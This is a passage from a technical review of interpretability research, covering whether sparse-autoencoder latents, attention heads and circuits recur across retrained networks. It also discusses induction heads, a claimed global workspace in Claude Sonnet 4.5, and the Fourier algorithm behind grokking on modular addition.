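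Some latents that appear in only one run are still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose found one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A researcher who trains only one SAE will miss some of these latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often across many runs. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones, but some of their latents had drifted towards less reproducible directions. Those directions apparently help with reconstruction, even if each contributes little.

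### Why the percentages differ

A reappearance rate averaged over all latents equals the average share of one SAE's latents that have a match in another, so we can compare 0.75 directly with 42% and 30%. The results do not conflict, because they come from dissimilar SAEs.

Dictionary size is one difference. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) retrained SAEs of three sizes on a Gemini embedding model, a network that turns a whole text into one vector. The share of matched latents fell from 92% to 55% as the dictionary grew. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with only 15 latents on sentences from a model's written reasoning. When they retrained it with five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents matched.

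| Study | Network | Latents | Matching rule (cosine 0.7) | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 15 | One-to-one | 93% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 512 | One-to-one, decoder | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 4,096 | One-to-one, decoder | 87% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | Best match, decoder | 75% |
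| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 32,768 | One-to-one, decoder | 55% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, one MLP | 32,768 | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, one MLP | 131,072 | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | 30% |

The rows line up by size, but they also differ in other ways. Even within the Gemini experiment, the largest SAE allowed 64 active latents per text, while the smaller ones allowed 32. Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active latents lowers the overlap by itself. The encoder requirement probably lowers their own figures too, although nobody has measured by how much.

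The effect of dictionary size also varies with the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M. The share also varied with depth in GPT-2, where it was 22% at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10 with 16,384 latents.

The share of unstable latents depends heavily on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, it was 0.3% for SAEs with ReLU and the L1 penalty, compared with 9.8% for TopK SAEs with about as many active latents. The ReLU SAEs were more reproducible but less accurate, accounting for 83% of the variance in the activations, against 89% for the TopK SAEs.

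Finally, the amount of training data matters more for matching than for reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of strictly matched latents rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller samples, so it is a poor test of whether latents are reproducible. Some instability remained even with much more data. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion activations, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

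Researchers draw opposite conclusions from these numbers. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a list of the features a network uses. Peng and colleagues argue that such a list exists and that larger SAEs recover more of it, starting with the most common features. In their own cross-seed results, the number of matched latents rose from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856, even as the percentage fell. In a 4,096-latent Gemini SAE, 73% of the latents had a match in every larger SAE they trained. Their theory predicts that common features should recur more reliably than rare ones, and they observed this. But the results are also compatible with a stable core of common features and a long tail of rare ones that has no unique decomposition, and the theory's guarantees cover only features that are common enough.

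### The same plane with different axes

A latent can fail to reappear because the new SAE has missed something, or because the new SAE describes the same thing in other terms. A two-dimensional example shows how the second case arises. Suppose that part of a network's activations lies in a plane, and that each SAE has three latents for it. One SAE learns dictionary A and the other learns dictionary B:

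a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

b₁ = (0.5, 0.87), b₂ = (−1, 0), b₃ = (0.5, −0.87)

Dictionary A has latents pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and dictionary B has latents pointing at 60, 180 and 300. Every latent in A is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts in B, so the highest cosine similarity is 0.5 and no latent matches. Yet both dictionaries span the same plane, and either one can rebuild any point in it from at most two latents. The point (1, 0) is a₁ in A and b₁ + b₃ in B, while (0.5, 0.87) is a₁ + a₂ in A and b₁ in B.

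Now suppose that activations are equally common in every direction of the plane. Rotating the plane by 60 degrees turns A into B but leaves the distribution of activations unchanged, so both dictionaries have the same average loss. The seed alone determines which one the SAE learns, however much data it is trained on.

The result is different if the activations lie only at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Dictionary A then needs one latent of strength 1 for each point, while B needs two with a total strength of 2, so the L1 penalty is twice as large for B. A TopK SAE with k = 1 would do worse still with B, because its closest approximation to (1, 0) is half of b₁ or b₃, which leaves a squared error of 0.75. The loss is now lower with A, so two successful runs should agree.

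Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on a random fraction of the data and on all of it converge to the same latents as the dataset grows, provided that they share an objective, training finds its minimum, and that minimum is unique apart from the order of the latents. The minimum is not unique when activations are evenly spread. Paulo and Belrose instead attribute differences in latents to training, which can stop at any of the many local optima in an SAE's loss.

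Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether real unstable latents resemble the evenly spread plane by comparing the spaces that these latents span in different runs. They first estimated the effective number of dimensions, a measure that equals m when m directions matter equally. It was about 450 to 500 of the 768 available for unstable latents, and about 620 for equally large sets of stable latents. This is a modest reduction, and subspaces of that size overlap heavily by chance. In a more informative test, they took the r most important directions of the unstable latents in one run and measured how much of the unstable latents in a second run these directions captured. A random set of r directions would capture r/768 on average. The directions from the first run captured almost as much as the r best directions from the second run itself. A classifier trained to identify unstable latents in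 one run also worked nearly as well in another.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether shared subspaces can cause instability by making artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own directions, while the other 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every SAE and the 20 in only about a quarter of them, although the SAEs recovered the shared plane better than chance. This shows that shared subspaces can produce unstable latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that they explain all of them. Concepts that occupy several dimensions, such as days of the week on a circle, could cause this kind of instability in a language model.

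### Retraining the network

Researchers can also retrain the network itself and compare the copies neuron by neuron, without an SAE. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and looked for pairs of neurons that were active on the same text. They called a neuron universal if it had such a counterpart in the other models, and only a small minority did. This doesn't show whether the features recur, because if networks store features in superposition, two networks could encode the same features but distribute them differently over their neurons.

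SAEs can avoid this problem, but their decoder directions can't be compared across separate networks. A retrained transformer may have a rotated residual stream, and different models may not even have the same number of dimensions. We have to compare when latents are active instead. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation between the activations of two latents over the same texts. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

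Peng and colleagues compared features in two embedding models from different developers, Gemini and Nemotron, using an SAE with 131,072 latents on each model and about 89 million texts. Some 11,000 latents had a counterpart in the other model with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 had one of at least 0.5. The shared latents included ones for mechanical bearings, comments in source code, trade tariffs and half-angle identities in trigonometry. Chance cannot explain a correlation of 0.7 over so many texts, so some specific features recur in networks that differ in more than their random seed.

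However, 11,000 is only 8% of the dictionary. Each SAE had its own random start, and SAEs of this size disagree even when they analyse the same network, so 8% is not a measure of how many features the two networks share. Even two copies of the same network would score well below 100% in this comparison. The search for pairs was also incomplete, so 11,000 is a lower bound.

Researchers could separate the effect of retraining the network from the effect of retraining the SAE by training two SAEs on each of two networks that differ only in seed. If 55% of latents matched between SAEs on the same network and 50% matched between SAEs on different networks, by the same correlation rule, retraining the network would add little to the disagreement that SAE training already causes. If only 10% matched between networks, many features, or at least the way they divide into latents, would probably differ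 between the networks.

The SAEs in such an experiment need different seeds. Paulo and Belrose cite an earlier study that matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using a public collection of SAEs. The collection's developers told them that every SAE in it had started from the same seed, so the shared starting weights may have produced some of the agreement.

Some evidence also suggests that larger units recur more consistently than single latents. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by SAE latents are similar even across different language models. This fits the instability within shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues observed in one network, but a match between spaces is weaker evidence about any particular feature.

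### Features in untrained networks

Even a latent that recurs may not be a result of training. To test this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version used the weights from before training. Others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

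They scored the latents' interpretability with a common automatic method. A language model reads examples of text that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. A language model then uses that description to tell whether highlighted words in other texts activate the latent. If it succeeds, the latent gets a high score.

The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, but in the smaller models the trained version scored higher. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random input vector every time it appeared.

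The comparison with noise suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still receives text, and text is full of sparse, recognisable patterns. If the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z holds a few active features and the columns of D are their directions, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

W changes the features' directions but not which features are active, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may be able to find them in the output even though W is random. In small simulations, random ReLU networks sometimes made their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result each effect explains.

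The experiment undermines the common inference in this field that an SAE with a high average interpretability score has found something the network learned. A high score does not show the opposite either, and Heap and colleagues say that SAEs on trained models may still capture features that random models lack.

They found signs of this in another measure, the entropy of the words that activate a latent. A latent that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as we would expect if later features were more abstract. In random models it stayed low, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few words. High entropy is evidence of abstraction only together with a good interpretability score, because the version with noise also had high entropy throughout.

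Reproducibility separates trained from random networks more sharply than interpretability scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared and unstable ones dominated, over a wide range of cosine thresholds. The high stability on the trained network is therefore not simply a by-product of the SAE or of GPT-2's architecture. The interpretability scores of the random network could still be high. One possible reason for the instability is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the 16,384 latents in the dictionary. If a random network's activations encode little besides individual tokens, each SAE may learn a different subset of them.

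That control applies to retraining the tool. Matches between two networks need a similar control, because two untrained networks given the same texts could both have latents for the same words. Counting the matches between untrained versions of both networks would show how many of the 11,000 shared latents could have come from the text alone.

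## Whether the same circuits reappear

Two networks can share features but compute with them differently. To test whether a computation recurs, researchers have to find the components that carry it out, show that those components matter, and look for counterparts in another network. The choices they make at each step affect the answer.

### Finding a circuit and testing it

Activation patching measures how much one component matters, and path patching does the same for a single connection between components. An attention head's output normally reaches every later component through the residual stream, but path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from that head.

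Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) applies this to the whole network. It starts at the output, works backwards, patches each connection in turn and deletes those whose effect is below a threshold. This requires a separate run of the network for every connection. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates all the effects at once:

effect of a connection ≈ (∂M/∂h)·(h_clean − h_corrupt)

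Here M is the score for the output, and h is the signal on the connection, measured for the original input (clean) and for an altered one (corrupt). The estimate treats the network as linear, so it can miss effects that appear only when several connections change together. Barez and colleagues note that ACDC's result depends on the threshold and the order of the tests.

Once researchers have a candidate circuit S, they can ask whether the behaviour needs it and whether it is enough on its own:

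necessity = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(full network)

sufficiency = M(everything except S ablated) / M(full network)

Suppose a network scores 4 when complete, 1 without the circuit, and 3 with only the circuit intact. The circuit's necessity (the share of the score lost without it) and sufficiency (the share kept with it alone) are then both 0.75. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing such values with those for random sets of components of the same size. They also report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

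### How the induction head forms

In a text of the form A B … A, an earlier head copies information about A into the position of B. The induction head uses this information to find B from the final A and predict it as the next token.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, and it must raise that token's score. Because the tokens are random, memorised common phrases cannot explain the behaviour. A head anywhere in the network counts if it passes this test.

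Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how much a model benefits from context, they compared its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats (natural-log units). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to roughly 0.4 nats in models of many sizes and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

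The models' predictions changed as expected. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, they became better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the passage.

Timing alone cannot show that induction heads cause the improvement. Models might be learning to combine layers in general during the window, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues also had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, so two changes could appear simultaneous when they were not.

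They therefore altered the architecture. In a one-layer model, the key at B depends only on B, so a later A has nothing to match. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix in the key from the preceding position:

k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

where the model learns s, a number between 0 and 1. The key at B then contains A's key, and a single layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models did acquire the ability to benefit from longer context, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The one-layer result counts against the explanation that the improvement comes from learning to combine layers, since these models have only one.

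Ablation is the most direct intervention. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, the models lost almost all of their benefit from context. Removing the heads also reduced the benefit in small models with MLPs, but it is harder to show that the heads account for most of it there. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their largest models, so the evidence for those models is correlational.

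Smaller experiments have since studied the parts of the circuit separately. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes two-layer transformers that learned to choose the right label from examples in their context. They first guessed between the two labels they had seen, then abruptly reached 99.99% accuracy as induction heads formed. Cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The cut had a larger effect earlier in training, so the first-layer heads had at first helped predict the answer directly.

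*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a similar model to 19 adjustable quantities. The three that grew large during training together form an induction head. When the researchers trained only those three, the induction head emerged in much the same way and slightly sooner. In this simplified setting, its formation does not depend on the rest of the network.

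### The same heads in retrained networks

Many models contain at least one head that passes the test for induction heads. It is harder to establish whether every head in one network has a counterpart in a retrained copy. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, using 26 configurations of small language models that differed in depth, number of heads, optimiser and whether they had MLPs. They trained each configuration with 2, 4 or 8 layers 50 times, and each of two 12-layer versions of GPT-2-small five times, changing only the random seed between runs.

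Bali and colleagues compared heads by their attention patterns. For a text of T tokens, a head produces a T × T table of attention weights, in which row i shows how much position i attends to each position up to i. They computed the cosine similarity between the tables of two heads and averaged it over 100 prompts. For each head in one run, they found the most similar head in the same layer of another run, and averaged these best scores over all the other runs. Matching heads by similarity avoids relying on their order, which is arbitrary.

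In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average score was close to 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Scores were also lowest around the middle of the other 8- and 12-layer models. Allowing matches between layers raised the scores only slightly, so the heads had not simply moved to another layer.

These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because attention weights are never negative and so even unrelated heads have positive similarity. Consider one head that always attends to the preceding token and another that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. The first token can attend only to itself in either case. If H stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, the dot product of the two tables is H, and their squared lengths are T and H. Their cosine similarity is therefore

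H / √(T·H) = √(H/T)

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens. The example suggests that some of the fall may come from the measure.

Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resembled the other heads in their layer, while those in middle layers were more distinct. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, each will closely match a head in another run whether or not it has a true counterpart there. Subtracting the similarity between mismatched heads would show how much of the dip in the middle layers remains.

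Matching heads by attention pattern also ignores what each head copies from the tokens it attends to and how later components use that information. Two heads that both attend to the preceding token could pass on different information about it. An induction head may have little to do in a prompt without repetition, so its pattern on such a prompt is weak evidence of its function. If one network uses two heads to do what another does with one, the circuit may have recurred even though the heads don't match well.

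Bali and colleagues also tested whether unstable heads matter by setting each head's output to zero and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. They conclude that unstable heads become more important than their neighbours in deeper layers, but describe the correlations within layers as small and somewhat noisy. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The pattern is not yet established, but it is a reason to study unstable heads further.

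The evidence about weight decay is stronger. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with Adam and with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the attention-only models, with little change in accuracy. Layers with larger query weights also tended to be less stable. This correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, though in one it was only −0.03. (Two-layer models are excluded because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1.) How far heads recur therefore depends partly on the optimiser, as well as on the task and architecture.

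The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads that write to it, which is plausible because different heads can add up to a similar total. But Bali and colleagues scored the residual stream with CKA, so its scores are not on the same scale as the heads' scores. CKA can also be high by chance in wide layers. If each of the 100 prompts contributed one vector of 512 numbers, linear CKA would give unrelated Gaussian data a score of about 512/612, or 0.84. The study used a non-linear version, so this figure doesn't hold exactly, but judging the comparison would still require a shuffled baseline.

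In the developmental study *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters from four seeds, and analysed it without matching heads one by one. For every head and every token in a text, they computed a susceptibility, which measures whether small random changes to the head's weights that raised the overall loss also tended to make that token less likely. If so, the head probably helps to predict the token. The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, which place it at a point in a 16-dimensional space.

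Wang and colleagues plotted these points in two dimensions at several stages of training. As the induction circuit formed, tokens that continue a repeated sequence gradually separated from the rest. The circuit was largely complete by step 17,500 of 50,000. They also noticed a group of space and newline tokens in the plots, and from it identified a previously unnoticed mechanism for counting spaces. They report that the same kinds of token ended up in the same regions for all four seeds, with some differences.

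This supports the idea that the seeds divide up the task in similar ways, even if different heads perform the parts. But a single direction accounted for 95% of the variance in the main seed at the end of training, so plots from different seeds could have similar overall shapes without agreeing in detail. At the 95% confidence level, four successes in four runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%.

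### Heads that change while the algorithm stays

Heads can also change within a single training run. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed several circuits through training in models of different sizes. One of them identifies indirect objects, which helps the model continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Individual components of this circuit changed, but the algorithm they carried out did not. Once a circuit had formed, the set of components in it usually became stable, especially in larger models, though it sometimes changed considerably late in training. Larger models used more components for the same task.

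A circuit can therefore keep the same algorithm during training while the heads that implement it change. If head 3 stops attending to the preceding token and head 5 starts doing so, someone who ablates head 3 in a later checkpoint will wrongly conclude that the circuit has disappeared. Retesting every head for that function avoids this mistake.

The later results from Bali and colleagues are consistent with this, since they found larger differences between heads than in the residual stream. But they did not test whether the unstable heads carry out the same algorithms in different runs. The Pythia experiments in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* showed that when new attention patterns appear can also vary with the seed.

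A coarser description makes an algorithm appear more stable. The description "find the name that occurs only once" fits almost any network that solves the task with Mary and John, because it does little more than restate the task. A claim that the algorithm recurs is informative only if the description includes intermediate steps that a different solution would not have.

### Several circuits for one network

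Even when circuits are described in detail, a network may have more than one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Deleting neurons and connections from a network that computed XOR, in every possible combination, left 85 subnetworks that still computed it perfectly. On average, each subnetwork had 536 consistent interpretations in which every neuron acted as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A second search started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold their intermediate results. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

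There are at least two reasons for such large numbers. One is redundancy. Let a and b be the inputs, and suppose that a network has four hidden neurons:

p = ReLU(a + b), q = ReLU(a + b − 1), r = ReLU(a − b), s = ReLU(b − a)

The network answers 1 if p − 2q + r + s exceeds 0.5. The neurons p and q compute "a or b, but not both", while r and s compute the equivalent "a without b, or b without a". Either pair is sufficient by itself, so neither is necessary. Both circuits are present, so a complete explanation would include both.

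The other reason is that one neuron can fit different gates. Suppose a second network answers 1 when u + v exceeds 1.25, with

u = ReLU(a − b + 0.5) and v = ReLU(b − a + 0.5)

To interpret u and v as logic gates, we have to choose a cutoff above which a neuron counts as 1.

| a, b | u | v | XOR | u, v with cutoff 1 | u, v with cutoff 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
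| 1, 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two descriptions of the circuit are right for all four inputs. With a cutoff of 1, u means "a and not b", and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. With a cutoff of 0.25, u means "a or not b", and the output is 1 unless both neurons are 1.

An intervention can distinguish the two descriptions. If we run the network on (0, 0) but replace u with 1.5, its value for (1, 0), the sum becomes 2 and the answer changes to 1. The description with cutoff 1 predicts this change, because u counts as 0 before the replacement and 1 after it. The description with cutoff 0.25 wrongly predicts no change, because u counts as 1 both times.

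However, interventions do not always narrow the candidates to one explanation. The 159 matches had already passed an intervention test, in which Méloux and colleagues took the value of an intermediate result from another input, inserted it into both the algorithm and the network, and required their outputs to agree every time. Some of the matches may still be redundant copies.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. For a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers searched only the small final layers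 and found 3,209 valid circuits.

Whether this undermines circuit research depends on what an explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge the pragmatic view that an explanation can be good enough if it helps to predict and control the network's behaviour, even if other explanations do so equally well. They cite a debate in which Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate pathways the network does not normally use, and Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation was still useful for prediction and control. The pragmatic view is less satisfactory if the aim is to learn whether two networks work in the same way.

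Another reply is that better criteria could narrow the choice. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component. In the network with the neurons p, q, r and s, this would exclude any explanation that mentions only one pair.

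The problem may also be milder in language models, which learn many tasks at once and have less spare capacity for each. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

If a network contains 85 perfect circuits, two searches of it can return different ones. Differences between the circuits found in networks trained from different seeds may therefore come from the search method, as with sparse autoencoders, and researchers also need to repeat the search on each network. A more direct test is to intervene on one network to check whether it carries out the algorithm found in the other.

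### A claimed workspace in a large model

Most circuits concern one narrow behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) makes a claim about how a whole model is organised. It studies Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compares it with the brain as described by global workspace theory. The theory holds that the brain has many specialised processors and a small shared workspace. In this account, information in the workspace is available for speech, planning and reasoning, while the rest of the processing happens automatically.

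To look for something similar, Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens. At each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over positions t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns the final layer into token scores gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. An activation along the direction for "Spanish" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word now or later. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of sparse, non-negative combinations of these directions.

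Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" and "Franc" as the old currency. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. Suppressing the J-space more broadly left the model fluent but made it worse at complex reasoning. These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the J-space for some tasks and not for others.

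In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) discuss how close the parallel is. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory for the brain, consider the finding a landmark. They point out that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer, which fits the idea of a small workspace. However, it can contain about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. Later analyses suggested that these concepts belong to about six coherent ideas. Dehaene and Naccache also note that the brain sustains its workspace with feedback loops, which are largely absent from the model. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model reproduces the brain's full architecture, and take no position on whether it has subjective experience.

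Some of the structure follows from the design of the model and the method. Every transformer has a residual stream, so a shared channel exists before training. The J-lens selects directions for their effect on later words, so finding that the model can report them is not a separate discovery. It is more surprising that the same directions matter for silent reasoning. Because there are more J-lens directions than dimensions, an activation can be split into them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues limit how many may be active, but describe that limit as somewhat arbitrary. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, although they discuss extending it to longer phrases.

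Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote one of the published commentaries. According to their introduction, he independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, which makes it less likely that those findings are peculiar to Claude. Testing whether the J-space is stable across seeds would require training the same model again from different random seeds and repeating the same interventions on each copy.

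## Networks trained on modular addition and other group operations

Networks trained on modular addition are easier to study than language models because the symmetries of the task are known exactly, whereas researchers who search a language model for circuits do not know in advance which algorithm they will find. The task is to compute a + b mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. On a clock, where p = 12, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Under this addition, the numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a cyclic group, which has the same structure as the rotations of a regular polygon with p sides.

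In the standard experiment, every number is a separate token, and nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4. The network is trained on only some of the p² possible pairs. It can memorise those, but it needs a rule to get the others right.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule that a small transformer had learned. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The network places a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and b at (cos wb, sin wb). Increasing a by 1 turns its point by the angle w, and p such steps bring it back to where it started. The network then multiplies and adds these coordinates to get the point for a + b:

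cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) · sin wc

For a given c, cos wc and sin wc are constants, so fixed output weights are enough for this step. If p is prime, the score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

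Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The right answer is 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. With k = 1, the answer 2 scores 1, and its nearest rivals, 1 and 3, score cos(2π/7), or about 0.62. Adding the scores from other frequencies widens the gap:

| Frequencies | c = 2 | c = 1 or 3 | c = 0 or 4 | c = 5 or 6 | Lead over best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.38 |
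| k = 1, 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | 1.60 |
| k = 1, 2, 3 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.50 |

Every frequency gives the right answer a score of 1, but the wrong answers that score close to 1 differ from one frequency to another, so the scores of wrong answers partly cancel when added across frequencies.

Using several frequencies matters even more when p is large. With p = 113 and the single frequency k = 1, the right answer scores only 0.0015 higher than the next-best answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score about 2.6.

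### Generalising long after memorising

Power and colleagues first reported grokking, or delayed generalisation, on tasks such as modular addition in 2022. Nanda and colleagues reproduced it with a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs for training and strong weight decay. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the rest. Its test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs.

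To find out what the network had learned, they wrote its input embeddings as a sum of waves. There are 56 distinct frequencies for p = 113, since k and 113 − k give the same circle. Only six had substantial strength in the embeddings, and only five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) mattered in later parts of the network. A weighted sum of five terms cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each of these frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variance in the output scores. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a single frequency explained over 85% of the neuron's variance.

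Ablations showed that the network depended on these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the output scores raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The last step of the algorithm uses ten directions in the MLP's activations, one cosine and one sine per frequency. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random (log 113, or about 4.73).

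Nanda and colleagues ran the same ablations on earlier checkpoints to get two measures of progress. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the Fourier algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed, so it is low as long as the network can rely on memorization.

Up to epoch 1,400, excluded loss fell together with training loss, as we would expect from memorisation. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss hardly changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was gradually switching to the Fourier algorithm on pairs it already got right. Test loss dropped suddenly only at the end of this gradual change, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution.

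The usual explanation of grokking is a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Both fit the training pairs, but the generalising circuit can do so with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, grokking did not occur without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and with enough training data there was no delay between fitting and generalising. Barez and colleagues report that this explanation also correctly predicted two new effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised stops generalising when trained further on less data. In "semi-grokking", a network generalises after a delay but reaches only partial accuracy.

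Calculating these progress measures for earlier checkpoints requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks seemed to solve the same problem differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the algorithm above the "clock", because it adds angles as a clock hand does. They trained one-layer transformers with p = 59 and found a second algorithm in those whose attention was fixed to weight all positions equally. These networks cannot use attention to multiply, so they average the two points on the circle:

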